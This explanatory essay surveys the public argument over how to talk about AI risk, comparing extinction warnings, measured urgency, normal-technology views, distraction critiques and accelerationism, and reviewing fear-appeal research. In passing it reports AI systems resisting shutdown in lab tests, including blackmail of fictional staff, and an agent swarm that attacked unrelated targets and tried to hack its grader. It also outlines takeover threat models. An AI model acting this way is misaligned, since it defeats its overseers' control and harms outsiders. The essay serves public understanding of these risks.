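# Measured urgency and apocalyptic rhetoric in the public debate about AI risk

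## What the argument over tone is about

AI risk is the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems may cause, ranging from biased decisions and lost jobs, which are already happening, to catastrophe. Researchers, companies, politicians and campaigners disagree about how large that risk is and how to talk about it in public. Some warn of human extinction in the starkest terms. Their critics say such warnings frighten people to no purpose or distract them from more immediate harms. Those who give the warnings reply that reassuring talk is the real danger, because it encourages governments to wait.

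The argument concerns four kinds of harm. Present harms are those AI already causes. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by forty scientists and other experts, lists sexual deepfakes, which mostly hurt women and children, and chatbots that reinforce users' mistaken beliefs. The report links such chatbots to severe mental health crises, some of them fatal. Misuse means using AI as a weapon or for crime, such as to launch a cyberattack or design a pathogen. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' instructions and they cannot stop it. The panel wrote that developers lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, and that in laboratory tests some systems had already broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Concentration of power means that a few firms or governments own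 the most capable systems and escape democratic control, which can happen without any malfunction. According to the panel, the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%.

Existential risk, the most severe in the debate, is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most accounts of it involve superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field.

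People still disagree about how near such a system is, but frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time) has advanced quickly in 2026. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reported that AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, could reliably finish programming tasks of about half an hour. In July, the United Nations panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. As of December, agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week.

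Public argument matters to policy because governments have to decide before they have enough evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma: acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The dilemma is more serious when early choices narrow later ones (path dependence), and most serious when an earlier choice becomes very difficult or impossible to change (lock-in). While evidence is thin, policy depends a good deal on salience, or how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about.

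Politicians have taken up warnings about AI risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and criticised most of them, describe how this happened. In September 2023 the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated to the European Parliament the phrase "risk of extinction" from a statement that AI scientists and executives had signed that year. The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind that statement, helped to draft a Californian bill that would have imposed safety tests and legal liability on AI companies, but the governor vetoed it. In September 2026, as an Anthropic researcher's resignation post spread online, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

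### Labels for other people

Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress: its cause, size, date, victims and remedy. Two sources frame much the same scenario differently, and neither framing is false. Bengio and colleagues list loss of control under "malfunctions", next to ordinary unreliability, while Axios titled its news explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

Three terms recur in arguments over framing. Apocalyptic rhetoric presents AI catastrophe as near, total and likely or certain. It is usually a fear appeal, a message meant to change behaviour by describing a threat, though many fear appeals are modest, such as a warning label on a ladder. Complacent optimism is a critics' label for the view that the benefits will come and that handling the risks requires no new effort. Measured urgency means calling for early action while stating uncertainty and proposing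 steps proportionate to the evidence.

Few people accept the first two descriptions of themselves. TechTarget found that people use "doomer", a word for someone who expects or warns of AI catastrophe, more often as an insult than as a self-description. The word also covers views that have little in common. *What is an "AI doomer"?* points out that some people called doomers think extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifices to prevent it, while others think it is highly probable. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and he favours strong regulation. Yet Fortune (2025) reported that he told an interviewer, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer".

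The two sides call each other names. Fortune (2024) described the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes regulation, as an AI "boomer"; Andreessen had called the people worried about AI safety "a cult". Optimists also resent being called complacent. *(Somewhat) More Optimistic* describes regulation as both feasible and popular, but it also calls for a pause in building superintelligence and insists that "being optimistic doesn't mean being complacent".

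Nearly everyone in this debate wants to be seen as moderate. In *The AI Future*, a commentary on the website of the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) rejects "doom or delirium" in favour of gradual, rights-respecting governance. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp also reject extreme optimism and extreme pessimism, and they want to hold companies and other users of AI responsible. A writer's claim to be moderate therefore gives readers little idea of what the writer wants a government to do.

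### Five things a message can vary

Anyone who speaks about AI risk makes choices about severity, probability, timing, remedy and emotional tone, and can change any one of them without changing the others.

Some of the confusion is about severity, since "doom" can mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. They counted an outcome as "catastrophic" if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing such an outcome by 2030 on a business-as-usual path. Forecasting tournaments that set the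 threshold at around 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same year. The forecasters were different people, so the threshold cannot explain the whole gap, but a headline that reported either number as "the risk of AI catastrophe" would mislead readers.

People argue most about how probable a catastrophe is. Insiders use the term p(doom) for a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios collected several of these estimates, including 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who calls such numbers wild guesses. Yann LeCun, another eminent AI researcher, said only that doom is a lot less likely than nuclear holocaust. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 question about extinction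 or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so speakers can honestly quote figures from the same survey that differ by a factor of about three.

The Saeri panel looked five years ahead, while other forecasters have put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3% over the whole century. Some speakers give no date. When Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better methods of alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people want), and that "most people could die". He described how severe the outcome could be and what would lead to it, and implied a remedy, but gave no year. Proposed remedies range from a ban to compulsory testing to no new measures.

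Tone is what remains when the other four stay fixed. Suppose a group of scientists sees one chance in ten that AI will cause more than a million deaths by the end of 2036, and wants governments to require independent tests of new frontier systems. It could write:

> We estimate a 10% chance that AI will cause more than a million deaths by the end of 2036. Governments should require independent tests before any company releases a new frontier system.

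It could also write:

> We put the odds at one in ten that AI will have killed more than a million people by the end of 2036. Governments must require independent tests before any company releases a new frontier system.

Or else:

> We have a nine in ten chance of getting through 2036 without AI causing more than a million deaths. To improve those good odds, governments can require independent tests before any company releases a new frontier system.

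Evidence that refuted one of these messages would refute all three, but someone who read the second might well call a senator, while someone who read the third might just stop reading.

How alarming a statement sounds also depends on who hears it. Axios noted that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would the odds of a plane crash, as a risk no one would accept.

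Speakers seldom change only their tone. When the United Nations (2026) released its panel's report, one co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not do catastrophic harm. The other, Maria Ressa, said that the risks "to our species", among others, "are too high". Ressa's language is more emotional, but she also judged the risks to be too high, a question Bengio left open.

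Under the definition above, apocalyptic rhetoric depends largely on severity, probability and date, so a person can engage in it in a calm tone. Yampolskiy considers catastrophe almost certain, but he dryly compares the permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Complaints about tone are often about the lack of one of the other variables. A commentator in RealClearWorld (2026) called the "catastrophic language" about AI relentless and complained that it lacked specificity, citing a writer who had announced that the world was in peril without explaining what the peril was or how it would unfold.

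### The disagreement underneath

How people react to tone depends on how much danger they expect, so a calm voice sounds negligent to someone who expects disaster, and an alarmed one sounds hysterical to someone who doesn't. Much of the argument over tone is therefore a disagreement about what is true of AI, and researchers have tried in two studies to identify what the two sides disagree about.

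*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025 and was revised the following September, draws on 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technologists. The researchers had two language models break each guest's remarks on AI risk into a conclusion and its supporting premises, and a third model reconcile the results. The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims (one thing leads to another), value judgements and definitions. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, 9,182 pairs on existential risk alone, and looked for points where the two could not both be right. The researchers wanted to find root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else.

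On existential risk, causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, and values 11.1%. Facts about the present made up 19.0%, about half of what would be expected from their share of the premises. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from one catastrophic failure. The disagreement is therefore factual in a broad sense, since it concerns how the world works and what will happen, but nobody can settle it by looking up the present state of the technology.

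The method has weaknesses. The guests of one podcast do not represent the public, or even experts. The models had to infer many unspoken premises, including 42.5% of the value judgements, which is a concern because the study finds that values matter little. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but this supports the extraction more than the later sorting of disagreements. Koçak and colleagues point to a separate project in which opposing experts argued for months. It also traced their differences to forecasts and causal models more than to morals. The result does not hold for every AI risk. On AI companions, values and definitions seemed to matter more, though the sample was too small to be sure.

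Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, on their views of nine statements about AI and their knowledge of technical terms. The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views. People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs" and that talk of catastrophe overstates the risk. The "uncontrollable agent" view is that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that catastrophic risk deserves attention now.

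Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the results table). Far fewer were familiar with "instrumental convergence", the theory behind the worry, which holds that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final aim. According to Field's abstract, only 21% had heard of the term. In the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never met it or had only heard the name.

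Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this literature, but the data are only weak evidence for this. People who knew the term were less inclined to agree that talk of catastrophe overstates the risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and it could equally arise because worried people read more about the subject. About one in ten of those invited replied, and they may have been the more interested ones. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through the fellowship programme that funded the work. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, including a vivid near-future scenario and a neutral news article, and found no clear difference in how far opinions moved. But only 87 people got past that stage, about twenty per text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

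The clusters are also less sharply divided than two camps would be. In the same answers, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Since 77% thought their colleagues should worry about catastrophe, at least about a fifth of the respondents hold both views.

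## How the main positions frame AI risk

Many researchers hold mixed views of AI risk, but most of the writers who have shaped the public debate do not. Since 2023, these writers have taken five main positions: that AI could cause human extinction, that it calls for measured urgency, that it is a normal technology, that talk of extinction is a distraction, and that delay is the real danger. They differ in tone and disagree about how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, when powerful AI will arrive and what should be done. Blunter writers do not always expect powerful AI sooner; one of the bluntest expects it later than one of the most restrained.

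### The extinction warning

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). The letter was less specific about the danger than about the remedy, asking whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation without estimating how likely that was.

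Two months after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called for making "the risk of extinction" from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, date or detailed remedy, so Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could sign it alongside people who had just asked his company to pause. CGTN reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, signed the letter but not the statement. He wanted a pause but thought the extinction threat was overblown.

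In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, every human being will almost certainly die. They give no date, because they think the outcome is easier to predict than the timing. They want governments to agree to ban building superintelligence anywhere, and to enforce the ban by controlling the specialised chips that training requires.

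They argue that modern AI systems get their goals from training rather than from explicit programming, and that these goals will not be exactly the ones developers wanted. Instrumental convergence would then lead a superintelligence to seize power and resources, and people would die because they were in the way or might interfere. Critics often picture a machine obsessed with a single aim, such as making paperclips. Yudkowsky replies, in a passage reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, that a superintelligence with a hundred aims would be just as dangerous. He uses paperclips only because one aim is easier to explain.

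Yudkowsky and Soares speak bluntly because they mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. They write that they are not exaggerating for effect, and a gentler phrase would misrepresent what they expect to happen. Soares has also defended bluntness as a tactic. He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so people who sound embarrassed when they mention the danger teach others to ignore it.

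In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) praises the book as a call to take AI risk seriously but finds its account of how AI would kill everyone weak. Even if a superintelligence wanted to take over, he writes, someone would still have to explain how that leads to human extinction. The usual reply is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. This answers the demand for a detailed plot but is less effective against Marcus's complaint that such writers do not understand war. Luck, distance and numbers matter in war and not in chess, and defeating humanity is a smaller task than finding and killing everyone.

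The book's near-certainty is also far above the 5% median that AI researchers gave in 2023. A later survey found more worry, though still far short of near-certainty. Over half of the 1,580 researchers who answered in 2024 saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment (cited in Alexander 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*).

### Measured urgency

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei sets three rules for discussing the dangers of AI. The first is to avoid doomerism, by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". The second is to acknowledge uncertainty, since AI may advance more slowly than he expects and some risks may never materialise. The third is to intervene as surgically as possible, with simple laws that impose the least burden needed, because regulation often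 backfires and the sceptics it coerces might turn out to be right.

The rules restrain his tone and the remedies he proposes, but the danger he describes is enormous. He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appears in about 2027 and thinks ten times as fast as everyone else. Such a country might pursue hostile aims of its own or help terrorists. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it could put masses of people out of work or unsettle society in unforeseen ways. He writes that a competent official would call it "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

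Amodei rejects the argument that training must produce AI that seeks power. He calls it a vague conceptual argument that people have mistaken for proof, and says he has learned from a decade of building these systems that neat stories about them often turn out wrong. He accepts the weaker claim that training goes wrong in many strange ways, and that some of the resulting behaviour could be both persistent and destructive. In one laboratory test, Anthropic's model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button. Amodei concludes that misalignment is a real risk, though not one shown to be probable from first principles. He says "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

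In his essay, Dario Amodei expected powerful AI sooner than most forecasters do. He saw a "decent chance" of it within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. His remedies were modest by comparison. He wanted to start with transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make frontier companies disclose their safety practices, and to deny advanced chips to authoritarian states so that democracies could proceed more carefully. Stricter rules could come later if the evidence for them became stronger. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and countries would continue developing it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, nevertheless recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

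Amodei's tone is not always calm. He writes that humanity "needs to wake up", and ends his argument with "We have no time to lose". He objects to language reminiscent of science fiction, but takes one section heading from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and another from the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. He seems to object mainly to people demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

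### When a calm description is a euphemism

Mowshowitz liked much of Amodei's essay but attacked its tone. He believes that AI, on its present course, is likely to kill everyone, and he thinks Amodei's moderation hides the size of the danger and discredits people who describe it plainly. His main example is "autonomy risks", Amodei's heading for the possibility that AI systems take over. Mowshowitz would rather write "AI takeover" or "everyone dies". He writes that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying", because many people do not want to hear such a warning and polite wording makes it easy to ignore.

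He regards "doomerism" as a slur that lets Amodei distance himself from anyone more worried than he is. He and Amodei also disagree about whether alarmists caused the political backlash against AI safety. Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that the AI industry paints its critics as cranks without naming them. Stewart adds that Anthropic has reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company wrote that it should act as though the pessimists might be right until it had enough evidence that they were wrong. By January 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of danger before supporting much stronger action.

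Yet Mowshowitz is the less alarmed of the two about timing. He put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 below 10%, and he calls the 2023 pause letter a mistake. He wants people to describe the severity of the risk more plainly and to propose a remedy in proportion to it.

A calm description of a risk is a euphemism when it leaves readers who trust it thinking the outcome is less severe, less likely or further off than the writer believes. An engineer who writes that a bridge has a one in ten chance of collapsing this year and that the city should close it tonight is calm, but her readers learn how serious she thinks the danger is. If she wrote only of "structural performance concerns", she would be using a euphemism.

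Amodei's essay passes this test on timing. On severity, it passes only for people who read the section on autonomy risks, which repeatedly discusses AI systems that might exterminate humanity. Someone who sees only the heading would not guess that the section covers extinction. Most people encounter a 20,000-word essay through headings and summaries, so Mowshowitz is right that the label matters. He links to one summary with three million views that, he says, casts Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes.

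The essay is weakest on probability. Amodei writes that the odds are good but leaves out his earlier estimate of a 25% chance of a very bad outcome. Few people would call the odds good when the chance of disaster is one in four, so a reader who saw only the phrase would probably imagine a much smaller risk. The two statements may still be consistent, because the good odds depend on decisive action, but giving the estimate would have been more informative.

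Some evidence suggests that insiders soften their language on purpose. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that many executives and senior researchers phrase things in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is one person's account, though Marcus, who disagrees with Coxon about extinction, thinks Coxon is well placed to give it. Marcus also reproduces a post by Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, saying that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans and that he personally puts the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger's post is blunt, but it is also more exact than anything in Amodei's essay because it gives an outcome, a probability and a period.

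Mowshowitz's argument is weaker when he treats a disagreement about probability as a lack of candour. He thinks the present course will probably kill everyone. Amodei does not think so, and he represents his own belief accurately when he declines to say it. If Amodei is wrong, his estimate is at fault, and blunter wording would not correct it.

Mowshowitz has a fair case that Amodei's *On The Adolescence of Technology* shuts out people who speak plainly. Amodei does credit many people with years of "analytic and sober" thinking about AI risk. But his definition of doomerism combines a belief about probability with a manner of speaking, and he attributes the case for inevitable catastrophe to people who speak that way. A reader could easily conclude that anyone who expects extinction has stopped thinking. Amodei also says the case rests on a hidden assumption that AI would be "monomaniacally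 focused" on one narrow goal, which Mowshowitz calls a straw man. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay argues that a superintelligence would behave like a monomaniac however many goals it had, but that Amodei was wrong to call this a hidden assumption because people have argued carefully for it.

### Amodei's change of remedy

Readers also judge a danger by the proposed remedy, and a disclosure law suggests a modest danger. Less than eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging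 Face, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was minor, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the entire internet.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. He still thought the idea of a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

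By November, Amodei (2026) was asking for a longer list of laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, and the pace of frontier development. He still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He also objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. That is a reason to state the conditions behind any probability of disaster, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

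His remedy grew stronger after new evidence arrived, which can be read as an application of the January rules. But the evidence concerned the danger and did not make authoritarian governments easier to persuade. The difficulty of persuading them had been his main reason for thinking a slowdown impossible, so his view of what was feasible seems to have depended partly on how much he thought was worth attempting. On that point, the people who had asked him to speak more strongly in January look better in hindsight.

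Other critics of measured urgency object less to its wording than to who would carry it out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asks why an industry should police itself, especially when the suggestion comes from the man whose company is winning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, but still considers the best practices at Anthropic "woefully inadequate".

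### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that superintelligence, as usually described, is a coherent thing to plan for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both changed the world. They expect AI to have profound effects and deny being sceptics about it, but they doubt that a leap in its capabilities will quickly lead to a leap in its effects on people.

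Their reason is that a technology passes through several stages before it affects society. In slides presented under the same title, Narayanan gives an example of each. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Individuals learn to use the product, perhaps to make simple apps. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models do not remove the limits on the later stages. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) notes that American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks.

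Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy is resilience, the capacity to absorb and repair harms that nobody predicted. Since AI's benefits and harms appear when people deploy it, they think governments should concentrate on deployment, worry less about the speed of research, and invest in finding out what AI is actually doing. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical summary of their essay, oliviahelens writes that they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be normal. They believe people can control advanced AI from outside, without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

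Narayanan and Kapoor offer no probability of catastrophe and no date. When people who expect superintelligence soon asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. Asked about 2035 or 2045, they declined to describe a scenario because they think the outcome depends on political choices that no one can forecast. They think their view may already be the middle ground. They concede that the rival worldviews differ so deeply that if theirs is mistaken, it will probably be "wrong wholesale".

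Events over the past year have tested parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's position. In September 2025 they wrote that AI was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and a year later Amodei reported that it was starting across the industry. They had said in advance that such a development would not change their conclusion, because self-improvement cannot change laws or retrain workers. People have adopted conversational AI very quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow change is about institutions.

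The Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The agents attacked outsiders while a grader was still assessing their work, which suggests that an AI system can do harm before anyone releases it as a product. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting agents to the internet already counts as deployment, and that better barriers would have contained them. If so, deployment begins inside the laboratory, which somewhat weakens their advice to worry less about development.

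The critic oliviahelens accepts that the people she criticises may be roughly right about the labour market in 2035. She objects that they answer the wrong question, because AI might alter what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

### The distraction charge

In September 2026, as executives joined the calls for a slowdown, several commentators argued that talk of apocalypse hides the harm AI is doing now. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls such talk "highly convenient" for the people who profit from those harms. She points to data centres and military AI, and finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came just as Americans of all political persuasions were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. In her view, the effect would be the same whether or not the executives believe what they say.

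The charge comes from both left and right. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds the accusation that the warnings are marketing. David Marcus's Fox News column *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems* (2026) lists neglected problems, including social media addiction, biased algorithms and reform of Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

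Gary Marcus thinks at least some AI companies sincerely fear human extinction, and he expects superintelligence eventually, but he denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030. He believes a decade of alarm has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and says each new warning brings in billions more from investors. He considers that concentration of power a serious danger in itself. He signed the pause letter in 2023 and shows no sign of wanting weaker remedies.

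The argument depends on the premise that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. Researchers have tested this in experiments. Lennard offers little evidence for it beyond the timing, and her own examples count against it, since opposition to data centres and classroom AI grew during years when extinction was constantly in the news. Writers can also address both extinction and other harms. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI risks many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it causes extinction, and asks why ruthless private companies should have such power.

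Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, makes a version of the distraction argument that does not depend on public attention being limited. He says that companies fund ethics centres and work on the safety of their models as a substitute for legislation, which keeps talented people busy with non-binding projects. He cites the British government's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. One can check this claim by looking at which laws each company supports. Anthropic's record is mixed. According to Mowshowitz, it used the case for surgical regulation to argue against SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, even though he considered that bill remarkably surgical. He says it later supported the narrower laws that passed.

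Everyone who makes the distraction charge relies on an estimate of the risk, whether or not they state it. Front-page warnings would crowd out more important stories if the chance of extinction were one in a million, but at one in ten they would be among the most important news, even if they also benefited the people giving them. Gary Marcus explains why he thinks the near-term chance is negligible. Lennard declines to discuss how likely extinction is, so she can show that the warnings are useful to executives but not that they deserve less attention.

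### Accelerationist optimism

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. It remains the best-known statement of accelerationism, the view that society should develop technology as fast as it can. The manifesto reverses the usual warning about AI by presenting delay as the danger. According to 404 Media, Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that allowing deaths that AI would have prevented is "a form of murder". He also called AI "our Philosopher's Stone", after the substance that alchemists hoped would turn base metal into gold. His remedy is to leave development to free markets, which he says form a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward without end (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

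This argument is structured much like apocalyptic rhetoric. In it, the deaths are certain and have already begun, and anyone who hesitates is guilty. Mowshowitz found it ironic that Amodei reserved the word "quasi-religious" for pessimists, when the most religious statement Mowshowitz had seen recently was Andreessen's. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) object to the same image, saying that writers who share it treat AI as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only pure progress behind.

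Andreessen is right that delay can cause deaths. If AI would cure a disease in 2030 and the cure is delayed until 2032, people will die of it in between. Amodei agrees, and gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But Andreessen counts only the deaths that delay would cause. A slower schedule could still save lives overall if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe enough, and the manifesto contains no estimate of how large that reduction would have to be. The journalist at 404 Media also thought Andreessen was attacking a straw man, because most of the people he criticises like technology.

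The position still has powerful supporters. On 1 January 2026 Andreessen's firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 podcast episode in which he and his co-founder defend the manifesto. When Amodei proposed slowing down in September, Altman and Musk agreed within hours, but *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump rejected the plan as a gift to China, called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Trump's administration has since moved some way towards the people he was attacking. Amodei observed in November that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

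The table sets the five positions side by side, using the text or texts that state each most fully.

| Position | Severity | Probability | Date | Remedy | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction warning (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Everyone dies | Near-certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | None given | International ban | Blunt, literal |
| Measured urgency (Amodei) | Up to extinction | A real risk; odds "good" if people act | Powerful AI possible in 1–2 years from January 2026 | Disclosure laws and chip controls; from September, a slower pace | Sober, with urgent passages |
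| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Profound change; serious but manageable harms | None given | Gradual; no scenario | Resilience, better measurement | Even |
| Distraction charge (Gary Marcus, Lennard) | Present harms and concentrated power | Harms already happening; Marcus rejects extinction by 2030 | Now | Attention to existing harms and to the companies' power | Scornful |
| Accelerationism (Andreessen) | Preventable deaths from delay | Certain | Now | Free markets, no slowdown | Exalted, accusatory |

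## What experiments show about alarming messages

Every position in this debate includes a guess about how audiences respond. Mowshowitz thinks people don't notice restrained warnings, while Lennard thinks talk of extinction makes them overlook the harm AI is already doing. Researchers and campaigners have tested guesses like these by showing people messages about AI and asking what they then believed, supported or would do. A message can make people more worried without getting any of them to act, so the results seem to conflict if one lumps these outcomes together.

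### Fear and the chance to act on it

The best-known theory of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed in 1992. In this model, a person first judges how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she pays no more attention. If it frightens her, she then judges whether the recommended response would work and whether she could carry it out. If she thinks both are true, she acts to reduce the danger. Otherwise she tries to reduce her fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or dismissing the person warning her as a crank.

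Suppose a landlord warns his tenants that their boilers may leak carbon monoxide, which has no smell and could kill them in their sleep. A frightened tenant will probably buy a £20 alarm if he tells her that it will detect the gas. Without that advice, she may call an engineer, or she may dismiss the warning because she thinks landlords always worry too much.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, support some parts of the model better than others. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. On average, a fear appeal moved attitudes, intentions or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average recipient scored higher than about 61% of the people who got a milder message or none. Appeals worked better when they told people how to protect themselves, but they had some effect even without that advice.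 The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) applied a stricter standard, accepting only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond, and then measured what people did. Only six experiments qualified. In these, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when people also had an effective response. There is good evidence, then, that alarming messages work better when paired with a remedy, but much less evidence that alarm without a remedy makes people turn away.

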